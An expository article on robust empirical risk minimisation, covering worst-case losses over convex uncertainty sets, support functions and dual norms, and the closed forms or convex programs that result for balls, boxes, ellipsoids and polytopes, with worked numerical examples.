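# Robust empirical risk minimisation over convex uncertainty sets: closed forms, duality and numerical solution

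## What is robust empirical risk minimisation?

Robust empirical risk minimisation (robust ERM) fits a predictive model to data whose values the analyst knows only roughly. For each data point, the analyst states a set of values the point might have. The method then picks the model parameters with the smallest average loss when every point takes the value in its set that gives the largest loss. It joins two older subjects. Empirical risk minimisation is the standard way to train models in statistics and machine learning, and robust optimisation is the branch of operations research that looks for decisions that still work for every value of the uncertain inputs within a stated range.

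### The ordinary problem

Start with exact data. There are n examples, and example i consists of a vector x_i of d numbers, the features, together with a number y_i, the value to predict. For a rental flat the features might include its coordinates and its distance from the city centre, and y_i might be the nightly price. A linear predictor multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. With the d coefficients in a vector θ, the parameters of the model, the prediction is x_i·θ. The residual x_i·θ − y_i measures the miss, and a loss function f turns the miss into a penalty. Ordinary ERM chooses θ to

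minimise Σ_i f(x_i·θ − y_i).

Dividing the sum by n gives the average loss, which is minimised by the same θ, so either can be used. Most of what follows uses one of five losses.

| Loss | f(z) | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | z² | regression |
| Absolute | \|z\| | regression |
| Huber | z²/2 if \|z\| ≤ δ, and δ\|z\| − δ²/2 beyond | regression with occasional large misses |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | classification |
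| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | classification |

In classification, y_i is a label, +1 or −1, and the sign of x_i·θ is the predicted class. The loss is then naturally a function of the margin y_i(x_i·θ), which is positive when the prediction is right. *Specifying and Solving Robust Empirical Risk Minimization Problems Using CVXPY* (Luxenberg, Malik and colleagues, 2024), a note on a Python package for convex optimisation, uses one formula for both regression and classification by replacing the pair (x_i, y_i) with (y_i x_i, 0) in classification. All five losses are convex, meaning that the line segment between any two points on the graph never falls below the graph. The hinge and logistic losses never increase as z grows, while the three regression losses depend only on |z| and never decrease as |z| grows.

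### The robust problem

Now let each x_i range over an uncertainty set X_i. In the form that Luxenberg and colleagues use, robust ERM is the problem

minimise over θ in Θ: Σ_i sup_{x_i ∈ X_i} f(x_i·θ − y_i).

Here Θ is the closed convex set of allowed parameters, often all of d-dimensional space. Each X_i is convex, closed and bounded. The supremum, written "sup", is the least upper bound, which for these sets and losses is the maximum. If every X_i contains a single point, the problem reduces to ordinary ERM.

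The order of the two operations matters. The analyst chooses θ first, and an imagined adversary then picks the worst x_i for that θ. Suppose one feature has a recorded value of 2, a target of 5, and an uncertainty set from 1.5 to 2.5. The prediction is 4 with θ = 2 and 6 with θ = 3. The squared loss is 1 in both cases, so ordinary ERM ranks them equally. The adversary moves the feature down to 1.5 when θ = 2, for a loss of 4, and up to 2.5 when θ = 3, for a loss of 6.25. Robust ERM ranks the smaller coefficient higher because a large coefficient magnifies errors in the feature it multiplies.

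The formula keeps y_i fixed, but it can also handle an uncertain target if we treat −y_i as an extra feature whose coefficient must equal 1.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Data holders sometimes make features less precise on purpose. Airbnb masks the locations of its rentals, and Luxenberg and colleagues use a hypothetical version of this as their worked example. They divide London into 1 km by 1 km squares and give the model only the square that contains each flat. A flat's uncertainty set then contains every pair of coordinates in its square, with the other seven features fixed at their recorded values. Rounding has the same effect on a smaller scale, since an age recorded as 34 stands for a whole year of possible ages. A missing value is the extreme case, where the set has to be based on the feature's known range or its relation to the features that are present.

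The classical reason to treat data as uncertain is measurement error. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) lists it with two others. Some quantities, such as future demand, can't be known until after the decision, and some solutions can't be carried out exactly. If a manufacturer builds each part only to within 5% of the computed size, the effect is the same as if the data had been wrong by up to 5%. Likewise, rounding a coefficient of a linear predictor by some percentage changes the prediction exactly as rescaling its feature by that percentage would.

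Their engineering example shows how fragile an optimum can be. They designed a cantilever arm out of thin bars to be as stiff as possible under one given load. They measured stiffness by compliance, the energy stored in the deformed structure, which is lower for a stiffer arm. A force a tenth as large, applied elsewhere, gave a compliance more than 3,000 times the original one. The robust design had a compliance of 1.0024 under the main load, against 1 for the optimal design, and at most 1.003 under any of the small loads. Robustness therefore sacrificed very little stiffness under the main load, but there is no guarantee that the loss in performance will be as small in regression.

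Robust training can also guard against deliberate attacks. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) define robustness as acceptable behaviour under perturbations of training data or inputs, and they count attacks among the causes, along with noise, corrupted labels and shifts in the distribution. The best-known attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a trained model. In this case the training point may be accurate, and the set X_i describes how an attacker could later alter a similar input. The analyst trains the model against those alterations.

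One could instead put a probability distribution on the errors and minimise the expected loss, but the analyst may not know the distribution. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, add a computational argument from portfolio selection. With ten assets and 300 past monthly returns, eight instances of the exact probabilistic problem took about 5.2 hours to solve, while 600 robust instances took a little under ten minutes. On the original data, the exact solutions lowered the probability of loss by 2–3% at most. When the returns carried random errors of up to 2%, at least one of the robust approaches always did better. The example favours the robust approach, because a constraint on the probability of loss makes the exact problem NP-hard (no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP). For squared loss and feature errors of known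 variance, the expected loss is easy to compute, so using a worst-case set has to be justified by not knowing the distribution.

### Convex, yet out of a solver's reach

The robust objective is convex in θ for uncertainty sets of any shape. For a fixed x in X_i, the residual x·θ − y_i is affine in θ, so applying a convex f to it gives a convex function of θ. Suppose W(θ) is the worst-case loss over X_i, and two parameter vectors θ and θ′ are mixed with weights λ and 1 − λ. For every x in X_i, the loss at the mixture is at most λ times the loss at θ plus (1 − λ) times the loss at θ′, and so at most λW(θ) + (1 − λ)W(θ′). This bound does not depend on x, so it also holds for the worst x, which makes W convex. The robust objective is a sum of these worst-case losses, so it is convex too, and any local minimum is a global one.

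This is good news, but a solver still cannot take the problem as written. Give each data point a variable c_i that bounds its worst-case loss, and the problem becomes

minimise Σ_i c_i, subject to f(x·θ − y_i) ≤ c_i for every x in X_i.

The phrase "for every x" imposes one constraint for each point of the uncertainty set, and a convex set with more than one point has infinitely many. This makes the problem semi-infinite, meaning that it has finitely many variables but infinitely many constraints. Luxenberg and colleagues describe robust ERM as "convex, but not immediately tractable", and Bertsimas and colleagues report that the robust version of a convex problem is intractable in general.

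A finite list of scenarios can sometimes replace the infinitely many constraints. The loss is convex in x as well as in θ, so its maximum over a box (an interval for each feature) occurs at a corner, and it is enough to check the corners. But a box in 30 dimensions has 2^30 corners, more than a billion for every data point. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski reject scenario lists for this reason and aim instead for an explicit convex program of manageable size that is equivalent to the semi-infinite one.

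### Support functions and dual norms

The way to such a program starts from the fact that the loss depends on x only through the single number x·θ. What matters about X_i is therefore how large and how small that number can get. The support function of a set X answers the first question:

S_X(θ) = sup { x·θ : x in X }.

The smallest value of x·θ is −S_X(−θ), so the same function answers both.

Suppose X is a shape on a sheet of paper and θ is an arrow of length 1 from the origin. If we slide a ruler, held at right angles to the arrow, in the arrow's direction until it is about to leave the shape, the last point it touches is the x the adversary chooses to make x·θ as large as possible. S_X(θ) is the distance from the origin to the ruler at that position, with a minus sign if the ruler stops behind the origin. Doubling the arrow's length doubles S_X(θ).

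Many uncertainty sets are balls around a recorded value, and a ball needs a norm. A norm ‖x‖ is a measure of length: it is zero only for the zero vector, it scales with the vector, and it obeys the triangle inequality. The Euclidean norm ‖x‖₂ is ordinary length, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries, and ‖x‖_∞ is the largest absolute entry. In the plane their unit balls, the sets where the norm is at most 1, are a disc, a diamond and a square. The dual norm of θ is the support function of the unit ball:

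‖θ‖_* = sup { x·θ : ‖x‖ ≤ 1 }.

For θ = (3, 4), sliding the ruler across the disc gives 5, the Euclidean length of θ. The ruler last touches the square at the corner (1, 1), which gives 3 + 4 = 7, the sum of the entries. It last touches the diamond at (0, 1), which gives 4, the largest entry. In general, the Euclidean norm is its own dual, and ‖·‖₁ and ‖·‖_∞ are each other's duals. An adversary who can shift every feature a little therefore does damage in proportion to the sum of the absolute coefficients, while one who must divide a fixed total shift among the features does the most damage by putting all of it on the feature with the largest absolute coefficient.

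### Three kinds of adversary

In the problem so far, the adversary moves each point separately. The supremum is inside the sum, so how the adversary moves one flat's coordinates does not limit how it can move another's. This formulation suits rounding, masking and attackers who can alter every input up to a fixed limit.

Another adversary has a budget to share across the points. The uncertainty set U then contains whole data matrices, with x_1, …, x_n as their rows, and the supremum moves outside the sum:

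minimise over θ in Θ: sup_{(x_1, …, x_n) ∈ U} Σ_i f(x_i·θ − y_i).

Suppose there are two data points, the loss is absolute, and θ has Euclidean length 1. If the adversary may move each point by a distance of 1, it can raise the total loss by 2. If the two movements may total at most 1, it can raise the loss by only 1, however it divides the movement between the points. Much of robust optimisation can ignore this difference between separate and joint limits. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that when uncertainty enters only through constraints, each constraint must hold by itself, so one may replace a joint set with its separate projections. This replacement does not work for a sum of losses, because the points may be unable to reach their separate worst cases at the same time.

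The remaining adversary changes the distribution of the data. Ordinary ERM minimises the expected loss under the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each recorded point. Distributionally robust optimisation, the subject of a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replaces that one distribution by an ambiguity set 𝒫 and solves

minimise over θ in Θ: sup_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_P[f(x·θ − y)],

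where E_P is the expected value under P. Depending on 𝒫, this adversary can shift probability from easy examples to hard ones, or move it to values that nobody recorded. Some ambiguity sets contain every distribution with a given mean and covariance. Others contain every distribution within a given distance, the radius, of the empirical one. Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can share the same mean and covariance, so sets of the former type always admit some implausible candidates, whereas a radius can shrink to zero as data accumulate.

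### Origins

The set-based approach goes back to Soyster (1973), *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, which lets each column of a linear program's matrix range over a convex set and, for resource sets of a special form, solves the result through an auxiliary linear program. Soyster's model protects against all the coefficients being wrong at the same time, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski later called it the most conservative version of the approach. Little work followed for over two decades. Then El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimised the worst-case least-squares residual when the data matrix and targets are unknown but bounded, using about as much computation as one singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues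 (1997) studied much the same problem in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski supplied the general theory for convex programs in 1998. Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, minimised the worst misclassification probability over all class distributions with given means and covariances. *Robust classification and regression using support vector machines* (2006) treated bounded perturbations of the training data for support vector machines, a family of models that includes linear classifiers with the hinge loss. Kuhn and colleagues trace the distributional branch further back, to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

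### Three possible outcomes

The loss and the uncertainty set together determine whether the hidden constraints can be removed. In the best case, the worst-case loss has a closed form, an explicit expression in θ that one can type directly into modelling software, though a solver still has to find the best θ. Squared loss with the London squares has such a form. Luxenberg and colleagues also use each flat's known distance from the city centre to cut the square down to the part inside a disc. The smaller set describes the flat better, but the worst-case loss no longer has a closed form. The remaining option is dualisation, which replaces the adversary's maximum with a minimum over new variables and gives a larger convex problem that ordinary solvers accept.

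Some robust problems have no exact tractable form. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2002), in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems*, show that robust quadratic problems are usually NP-hard, even when the uncertainty set is a box, and they construct a semidefinite program (a convex problem over matrices) that approximates the answer. A London square is also a box, but that case is tractable because a flat's coordinates enter only one residual, and the adversary just pushes that residual as far from zero as possible. In the hard problems, the same uncertain numbers can enter many residuals at once, so a change that worsens one may improve another, and finding the worst combination can mean searching the corners of the box.

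## When is the worst case for one data point easy to find?

For a fixed θ, the adversary has to maximise a convex function of x, which is generally hard. Kilinç-Karzan and Nemirovski note in *Mathematical Essentials for Convex Optimization* that a convex function's behaviour near a point is enough to determine whether the point minimises the function, but not whether it maximises it. A local search can therefore stop at a local maximum far below the global one. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), a paper on the loads that structures can bear, calls the maximisation very hard in the general case.

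Robust optimisation usually avoids this difficulty through assumptions about how the uncertain data enter the problem. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) describes the standard cases. If a constraint is affine in the uncertain data and the set is a box or an ellipsoid, the worst case has an explicit formula. If the constraint is concave in the data, duality can handle it. Robust ERM fits neither case because the loss is convex in x and usually not affine. It is still tractable because the loss depends on the d features only through one number, the output of the linear predictor.

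### From a set of points to an interval

As x ranges over X, the residual x·θ − y takes a smallest value L and a largest value H:

L = −S_X(−θ) − y and H = S_X(θ) − y.

The residual also takes every value between L and H. Because X is convex, it contains the segment between a point where the residual is L and a point where it is H, and the residual changes steadily from L to H along that segment. So instead of choosing a point in d dimensions, the adversary can choose a number z in the interval [L, H].

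On an interval, maximising a convex function is trivial. Any z between L and H is a weighted average λL + (1 − λ)H, and convexity gives f(z) ≤ λf(L) + (1 − λ)f(H), which is at most the larger of f(L) and f(H). Hence

sup_{x ∈ X} f(x·θ − y) = max{ f(L), f(H) }.

For example, suppose the adversary can move a recorded point (2, 1), with target 2.5, by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2. With θ = (3, −4), the prediction is 2 and the residual is −0.5. Since θ has length 5, the move can change the residual by up to 0.2 × 5 = 1 in either direction, so the residual can range from −1.5 to 0.5. Comparing the squared loss at the two ends, 2.25 and 0.25, gives a worst case of 2.25. An uphill search started from a residual of 0.2 would stop at 0.5, where the loss is a ninth of the worst case.

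The worst-case point is just as easy to find. For squared loss and a Euclidean ball, *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) shows that the adversary does best by moving the full radius of the ball parallel to θ, in the direction that makes the existing residual larger in absolute value. Here the residual is negative, so the adversary moves against θ, from (2, 1) to (1.88, 1.16), where the prediction is 1 and the residual is −1.5.

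*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) states the two-end result for a ball in any norm and any convex loss that satisfies a mild continuity condition. The theorem also holds in Banach spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions, so a data point could be an entire curve. The idea is older than this theorem. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) credits the classification version to Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015 and Yin and colleagues in 2019, and lists several separate proofs for regression.

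### Losses that need one end, and losses that need two

The formula gives the worst-case loss for a given θ. Choosing θ with a solver requires expressing that loss through convex constraints. Luxenberg and colleagues derive these constraints for two classes of loss, starting from a formulation in which c_i bounds the worst-case loss for data point i.

Suppose first that f never increases, like the hinge, logistic and exponential losses (the last is e^(−z)). The worst residual is then always the lower end, so the constraint on point i becomes f(L_i) ≤ c_i. Now introduce a variable z_i and require

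z_i ≤ L_i and f(z_i) ≤ c_i.

This pair of constraints is equivalent to the single one. If f(L_i) ≤ c_i, then z_i = L_i satisfies both. Conversely, if some z_i satisfies both, then f(L_i) ≤ f(z_i) ≤ c_i, because f does not increase between z_i and L_i. Writing out L_i and setting each c_i to its smallest possible value, f(z_i), leaves

minimise Σ_i f(z_i), subject to θ ∈ Θ and S_{X_i}(−θ) + y_i ≤ −z_i for every i.

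Each data point now has one constraint instead of infinitely many. The constraint needs to be an inequality because a support function, as a supremum of linear functions, is convex in θ. The points (θ, z_i) that satisfy the inequality therefore form a convex set, while those that satisfy the corresponding equation generally do not. Allowing slack does not change the optimal value, since a smaller z_i never lowers the loss. With the hinge loss, some slack may remain at the optimum, because any z_i between 1 and L_i gives a loss of zero when L_i exceeds 1.

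*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses this case. It applies the logistic loss to x·w − c‖w‖₁, where w holds the parameters. This is the lowest value x·w can take when an adversary may shift every feature by up to c.

Now suppose that f depends only on |z| and does not decrease as |z| grows, as with the Huber loss and the powers |z|^p for p ≥ 1. The adversary wants the residual of largest absolute value, which is the larger of H_i and −L_i. A variable z_i has to bound both:

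minimise Σ_i f(z_i), subject to θ ∈ Θ, S_{X_i}(θ) − y_i ≤ z_i and S_{X_i}(−θ) + y_i ≤ z_i for every i.

The argument for introducing z_i is the same as before, except that f is non-decreasing only for non-negative arguments, so z_i must be non-negative. The two constraints guarantee this, because adding them gives 2z_i ≥ H_i − L_i, and H_i − L_i is the length of an interval, which is never negative.

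Both problems contain x only inside a support function, where it appears linearly. Luxenberg and colleagues note that robust ERM does not at first look like a saddle problem, meaning one that is convex in the variable being minimised and concave in the one being maximised. The original loss is convex in both θ and x. But the product x·θ left after the reduction is linear in each, and linear functions are both convex and concave, so the methods for saddle problems apply.

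### Any convex loss

Some useful losses belong to neither class. A hotel that predicts demand may lose three times as much for each room it is short as for each empty room. If z is the prediction minus the outcome, the hotel's loss is f(z) = max(z, −3z), which is neither monotone nor symmetric.

The two-end formula still gives the right worst-case value, max{f(L), f(H)}, but its individual terms may not be convex in θ. Let X be the interval from −1 to 1, with y = 2 and squared loss. The upper end is H = |θ| − 2, and its square is not convex because it has a local maximum of 4 at θ = 0 between minima at θ = −2 and θ = 2. The lower end contributes (|θ| + 2)², which is convex and always at least as large, so the maximum of the two is convex. But modelling software that checks convexity term by term would reject the expression.

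The remedy is to split the loss at a minimiser m:

f₊(z) = f(max(z, m)) and f₋(z) = f(min(z, m)).

The function f₊ is constant up to m and equals f from there on, so it is convex and non-decreasing. The function f₋ equals f up to m and is constant from there on, so it is convex and non-increasing. At every z, f(z) is the larger of f₊(z) and f₋(z). A convex loss on the real line without a minimiser, such as the logistic loss, always falls or always rises, so it needs only one part.

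The supremum of a maximum is the maximum of the suprema, so the adversary can treat the parts separately. The non-decreasing part is largest at H and the non-increasing part at L, which gives

sup_{x ∈ X} f(x·θ − y) = max{ f₊(S_X(θ) − y), f₋(−S_X(−θ) − y) }.

Each term is now convex in θ, because a non-decreasing convex function of a convex function is convex. Kilinç-Karzan and Nemirovski state this rule in a more general form. It applies directly to the first term. It also applies to the second, which equals h(S_X(−θ) + y), where h(t) = f₋(−t) is convex and non-decreasing. In the example with the bump, m = 0 and the first term becomes max(0, |θ| − 2)², which is flat between the old valleys.

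For the hotel, f₊(z) = max(z, 0) and f₋(z) = max(−3z, 0), so the worst-case loss is the larger of H and −3L. If the residual can lie anywhere from −1 to 2, the worst case is −1, which gives a loss of 3, even though 2 is the larger error.

A solver can take the general problem in the form

minimise Σ_i c_i, subject to θ ∈ Θ and, for every i,
S_{X_i}(θ) − y_i ≤ p_i, f₊(p_i) ≤ c_i,
S_{X_i}(−θ) + y_i ≤ −q_i, f₋(q_i) ≤ c_i,

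with two extra variables, p_i and q_i, for each point. So the monotonicity assumption of Luxenberg and colleagues is a convenience and not a limit of the method. It lets the user type in the loss as it stands, instead of finding its minimiser and supplying two parts.

Their helper function asks the user which of the two classes the loss belongs to, and they warn that it does not check the answer, because no general check is possible. Suppose a user declares the hotel's loss, max(z, −3z), symmetric when the residual ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. The program sets z_i to 1.5 and reports a worst-case loss of 1.5, but the true worst case is 4.5. It gives no error message, because the loss is still a valid convex function.

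### Sets that are not convex

The robust problem assumes that every X_i is convex, but real uncertainty often has gaps. For example, a flat may be at one of two addresses, or the number of rooms written on a form could be a 2 or a 4 but not a 3.

If the loss is convex, filling the gaps in an uncertainty set E does not change the worst-case loss. The filled set is the convex hull of E, which is the smallest convex set that contains E and consists of all weighted averages of points in E. Kilinç-Karzan and Nemirovski prove that a convex function has the same supremum over E as over its hull. If x̄ is a weighted average of points x_1, …, x_k of E, then by convexity the loss at x̄ is at most the average of the losses at x_1, …, x_k with the same weights, and so at most the largest of those losses. *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) gives the corresponding result for linear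 programs, where replacing an uncertainty set by its closed convex hull leaves the robust problem unchanged.

For the flat with two possible addresses, the analyst can use the whole segment between them as the uncertainty set, because the points in between don't make the worst case any worse. If each address is known only to within a square, the analyst can use the convex hull of the two squares. Assuming convex sets therefore loses no generality and adds no conservatism, provided that the analyst can describe the hull. This is easy for a short list of points. For the 0–1 vectors that satisfy a collection of linear constraints, the hull may be too complicated to write down, and computing the support function then means solving an integer program.

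The loss does not have to be convex for this argument to work, as long as the values of z with f(z) ≤ c form an interval for each number c. The misclassification loss, which is 1 for a margin of zero or less and 0 otherwise, meets this condition. The adversary's problem is therefore still easy, although the analyst's is not, because the number of misclassified points is not convex in θ. The argument also relies on the predictor being linear. With a neural network, the loss is generally not convex in x, and a point in the gap can be the worst one.

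### Labels and uncertain targets

In classification, replacing the pair (x, y) with (yx, 0) also changes the uncertainty set. The set is unchanged for a label of +1 and reflected through the origin for a label of −1. The smallest margin is −S_X(−θ) for a positive example and −S_X(θ) for a negative one, because the adversary pushes the score x·θ down in the first case and up in the second. An intercept is a feature fixed at 1, which becomes a feature fixed at y.

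The same device applies if the adversary may also flip any label. The product yx then ranges over the union of X and −X, which usually has a gap, and the smallest margin is the negative of the larger of S_X(θ) and S_X(−θ). Their sum is the width of the score's range, so the larger one cannot be negative and the smallest margin cannot be positive. With a non-increasing loss, no θ then has a lower worst-case loss than θ = 0, which gives every point a margin of zero. Training is therefore pointless against an adversary with unlimited flips, and a useful model of label errors has to limit the flips across the whole dataset.

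A numerical target can be uncertain in a less destructive way. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, absorb the uncertainty into the loss. For a single target known to within η, their construction gives the new loss

f̄(z) = max{ f(z + δ) : |δ| ≤ η }.

It is convex because it is a maximum of shifted copies of f, and everything above applies to it unchanged. A non-increasing loss becomes f(z − η), and a loss that grows with |z| becomes f(|z| + η). Both ends of the residual interval move outwards by η.

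This works when the error in the target is unrelated to the errors in the features. If one limit covers both, the analyst can again treat −y as an extra feature with a fixed coefficient of 1, so that the uncertainty set describes features and target together. *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems* does something similar, using an extra variable fixed at −1 to turn an uncertain right-hand side into an uncertain coefficient. In the earlier example, with θ = (3, −4), an error of up to 0.2 in the features and a separate error of up to 0.2 in the target can shift the residual by 1.2. If the combined error vector has a length of at most 0.2, the largest shift is 0.2 × √26, or about 1.02.

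## Which uncertainty sets give a closed form?

The support function of an uncertainty set gives both ends of the residual interval, and these determine the worst-case loss. A data point therefore has an explicit worst-case loss whenever its uncertainty set has an explicit support function. Many common sets have one, but the best θ may still have no closed form.

### An explicit loss is not an explicit solution

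In ordinary least squares, "closed form" usually refers to the best θ, which is found by setting the derivative of the loss to zero and solving the resulting d linear equations. In robust ERM, the best θ rarely has a closed form, and the closed forms that exist are usually for the worst-case loss alone.

Squared loss with Euclidean balls of radius ρ shows the gap. Let r_i = x̄_i·θ − y_i be the residual at the recorded point x̄_i. The worst-case loss for point i is (|r_i| + ρ‖θ‖₂)², as derived below, and the sum over n points expands to

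Σ_i r_i² + 2ρ‖θ‖₂ Σ_i |r_i| + nρ²‖θ‖₂².

The first and last terms are quadratic in θ, so their derivatives are linear, as in least squares. The middle term's derivative is not linear, because it depends on the sign of every residual and on the direction of θ, which we don't know before finding θ.

With a single data point, the best θ has a closed form. If ρ is smaller than ‖x̄‖₂, it is y x̄/‖x̄‖₂², which fits the recorded point exactly. If ρ is larger, it is zero, because the ball then contains the origin and the features carry no reliable information about the target. With many points, each favouring a different θ, there is no closed form in general.

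*RIGID* (Aghasi, Feizollahi and Ghadimi, 2022), a method for linear regression with missing features, illustrates both meanings. The paper derives an explicit worst-case loss, then computes the coefficients with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), an iterative algorithm that splits a problem into easier pieces. Each update has its own formula, but finding the coefficients takes repeated updates. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* also starts from explicit worst-case losses and focuses mostly on minimising them.

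### The Euclidean ball and the ellipsoid

Most standard sets are symmetric around the recorded point x̄, so if the adversary can add a displacement u, it can also subtract it. Let r be the residual at x̄ and s(θ) the largest value of u·θ over the allowed displacements. The residual ranges from r − s(θ) to r + s(θ), so the worst-case loss depends on the set only through s(θ). It is f(|r| + s(θ)) if f(z) depends on |z| and grows with it, and f(r − s(θ)) if f is non-increasing.

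For the Euclidean ball, the displacement satisfies ‖u‖₂ ≤ ρ. Take any two vectors a and b of length 1. The squared length of a − b cannot be negative, and it equals 2 − 2a·b, so a·b ≤ 1. Applying this to u/‖u‖₂ and θ/‖θ‖₂ gives

u·θ ≤ ‖u‖₂‖θ‖₂ ≤ ρ‖θ‖₂.

The displacement u = ρθ/‖θ‖₂ turns both inequalities into equalities when θ ≠ 0, and both sides are zero when θ = 0, so s(θ) = ρ‖θ‖₂. Luxenberg and colleagues give the resulting losses, f(|r| + ρ‖θ‖₂) and f(r − ρ‖θ‖₂), as their basic examples of a closed form.

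A ball treats every feature alike, which is a poor description if one sensor is ten times as accurate as another or if errors tend to occur together. An ellipsoid can represent both. Let C be a positive definite matrix, meaning a symmetric matrix with θᵀCθ > 0 for every nonzero θ. It is often the covariance matrix of the errors, with their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The ellipsoid of radius γ around x̄ contains every x with

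(x − x̄)ᵀC⁻¹(x − x̄) ≤ γ².

Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, find its support function by a change of variables. Let C^(1/2) be the positive definite matrix whose square is C, and let v = C^(−1/2)(x − x̄). The condition on x becomes ‖v‖₂ ≤ γ, so v ranges over an ordinary ball. The effect on the prediction is

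(x − x̄)·θ = (C^(1/2)v)·θ = v·(C^(1/2)θ),

where the last step uses the symmetry of C^(1/2). This is the ball problem again, with C^(1/2)θ in place of θ. Hence

s(θ) = γ‖C^(1/2)θ‖₂ = γ√(θᵀCθ).

The adversary attains this value by moving the point along Cθ, rather than θ, to x = x̄ + γCθ/√(θᵀCθ). If C is the covariance matrix of the errors, √(θᵀCθ) is the standard deviation of the error they cause in the prediction, and γ is the number of these standard deviations by which the adversary can shift the prediction.

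### Three balls of the same radius

With θ = (3, 4), a recorded point x̄ = (1, 1) and a target of 5, the prediction is 7 and the residual is 2, so the squared loss is 4. The adversary can move the point by up to 0.2, measured in each of three norms in turn.

| Set | Dual norm of θ | Largest shift in the prediction | A worst point | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | 4 | 0.8 | (1, 1.2) | 2.8² = 7.84 |
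| Euclidean ball | 5 | 1.0 | (1.12, 1.16) | 3² = 9 |
| Box | 7 | 1.4 | (1.2, 1.2) | 3.4² = 11.56 |

The order follows from the dual norms 4, 5 and 7. The order is the same for every θ because the ℓ1 ball lies inside the Euclidean ball of the same radius, which lies inside the box, and a larger set can only help the adversary. The differences depend on θ. The three dual norms are equal if θ has a single nonzero entry, but they are 1, 10 and 100 if θ has 100 entries, all equal to 1.

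A radius therefore means little unless the norm is also given. For example, a box of radius 0.2 in 100 dimensions has corners at a Euclidean distance of 2 from its centre. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* calls the box the most conservative of the usual sets, because all the uncertain values can reach their limits at the same time.

With an ellipsoidal set, the loss depends on how the errors are correlated. When γ = 1 and both errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, uncorrelated errors give the Euclidean ball, with a largest shift of 1 and a loss of 9. A correlation of 0.5 raises the largest shift to 1.22 and the loss to 10.35. A correlation of −0.5 lowers them to 0.72 and 7.40, because both coefficients are positive, so errors of opposite sign partly cancel in the prediction.

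### The standard sets

In the table below, x̄ is the centre of a set. A linear program (LP) has a linear objective and linear constraints. A convex quadratic program (QP) allows a quadratic objective. A second-order cone program (SOCP) also allows constraints that bound the Euclidean length of a linear expression by another linear expression.

| Uncertainty set | Support function S_X(θ) | Resulting problem |
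|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ball, ‖x − x̄‖₂ ≤ ρ | x̄·θ + ρ‖θ‖₂ | SOCP |
| Box, ‖x − x̄‖_∞ ≤ ρ | x̄·θ + ρ‖θ‖₁ | LP or QP |
| ℓ1 ball, ‖x − x̄‖₁ ≤ ρ | x̄·θ + ρ‖θ‖_∞ | LP or QP |
| p-norm ball, ‖x − x̄‖_p ≤ ρ, with 1 < p < ∞ | x̄·θ + ρ‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 | SOCP for rational p |
| Ellipsoid with matrix C and radius γ | x̄·θ + γ√(θᵀCθ) | SOCP |
| Polytope with vertices v_1, …, v_K | largest of v_1·θ, …, v_K·θ | LP or QP |
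| At most Γ coordinates deviate, coordinate j by at most a_j | x̄·θ + sum of the Γ largest values of a_j\|θ_j\| | LP or QP |

Where the last column lists more than one option, absolute and hinge losses give an LP, and squared and Huber losses give a QP. The logistic loss needs a solver that also handles exponentials. The column applies when any constraints on θ itself are linear.

The rows for the box and the ℓ1 ball use the duality of ‖·‖₁ and ‖·‖_∞. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial (2012), in *Deriving robust counterparts of nonlinear uncertain inequalities*, give the general p-norm rule, which is based on Hölder's inequality, u·θ ≤ ‖u‖_p‖θ‖_q. For p = 3, q is 1.5, so the dual norm of (3, 4) is about 5.58 and the worst-case loss in the example is 9.71, between the values for the Euclidean ball and the box.

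For a polytope X, the work needed to find S_X(θ) depends on how the set is described as well as on its shape. A linear function reaches its maximum over a polytope at a vertex, so given a list of K vertices, one can find S_X(θ) by comparing K numbers. Shivaswamy and colleagues note that this can take less computation than describing the same set by inequalities. It can also take far more. For example, a box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion vertices but only 60 faces, while the ℓ1 ball has 60 vertices and more than a billion faces. Both have short formulas because of their special structure, but for a general polytope described only by inequalities, finding S_X(θ) means solving a linear program.

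The last row of the table suits data in which a few entries may be badly wrong and the rest are right. A deviating coordinate can add up to a_j|θ_j| to the prediction, so the adversary picks the Γ coordinates with the largest products. This set is not convex when Γ is smaller than the number of uncertain coordinates. With Γ = 1, for example, the displacements (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) are both possible, but their average changes two coordinates. As with other sets that have gaps, one can pass to the convex hull without changing the worst case. The hull replaces the count by a budget:

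|u_j| ≤ a_j for every j, and Σ_j |u_j|/a_j ≤ Γ.

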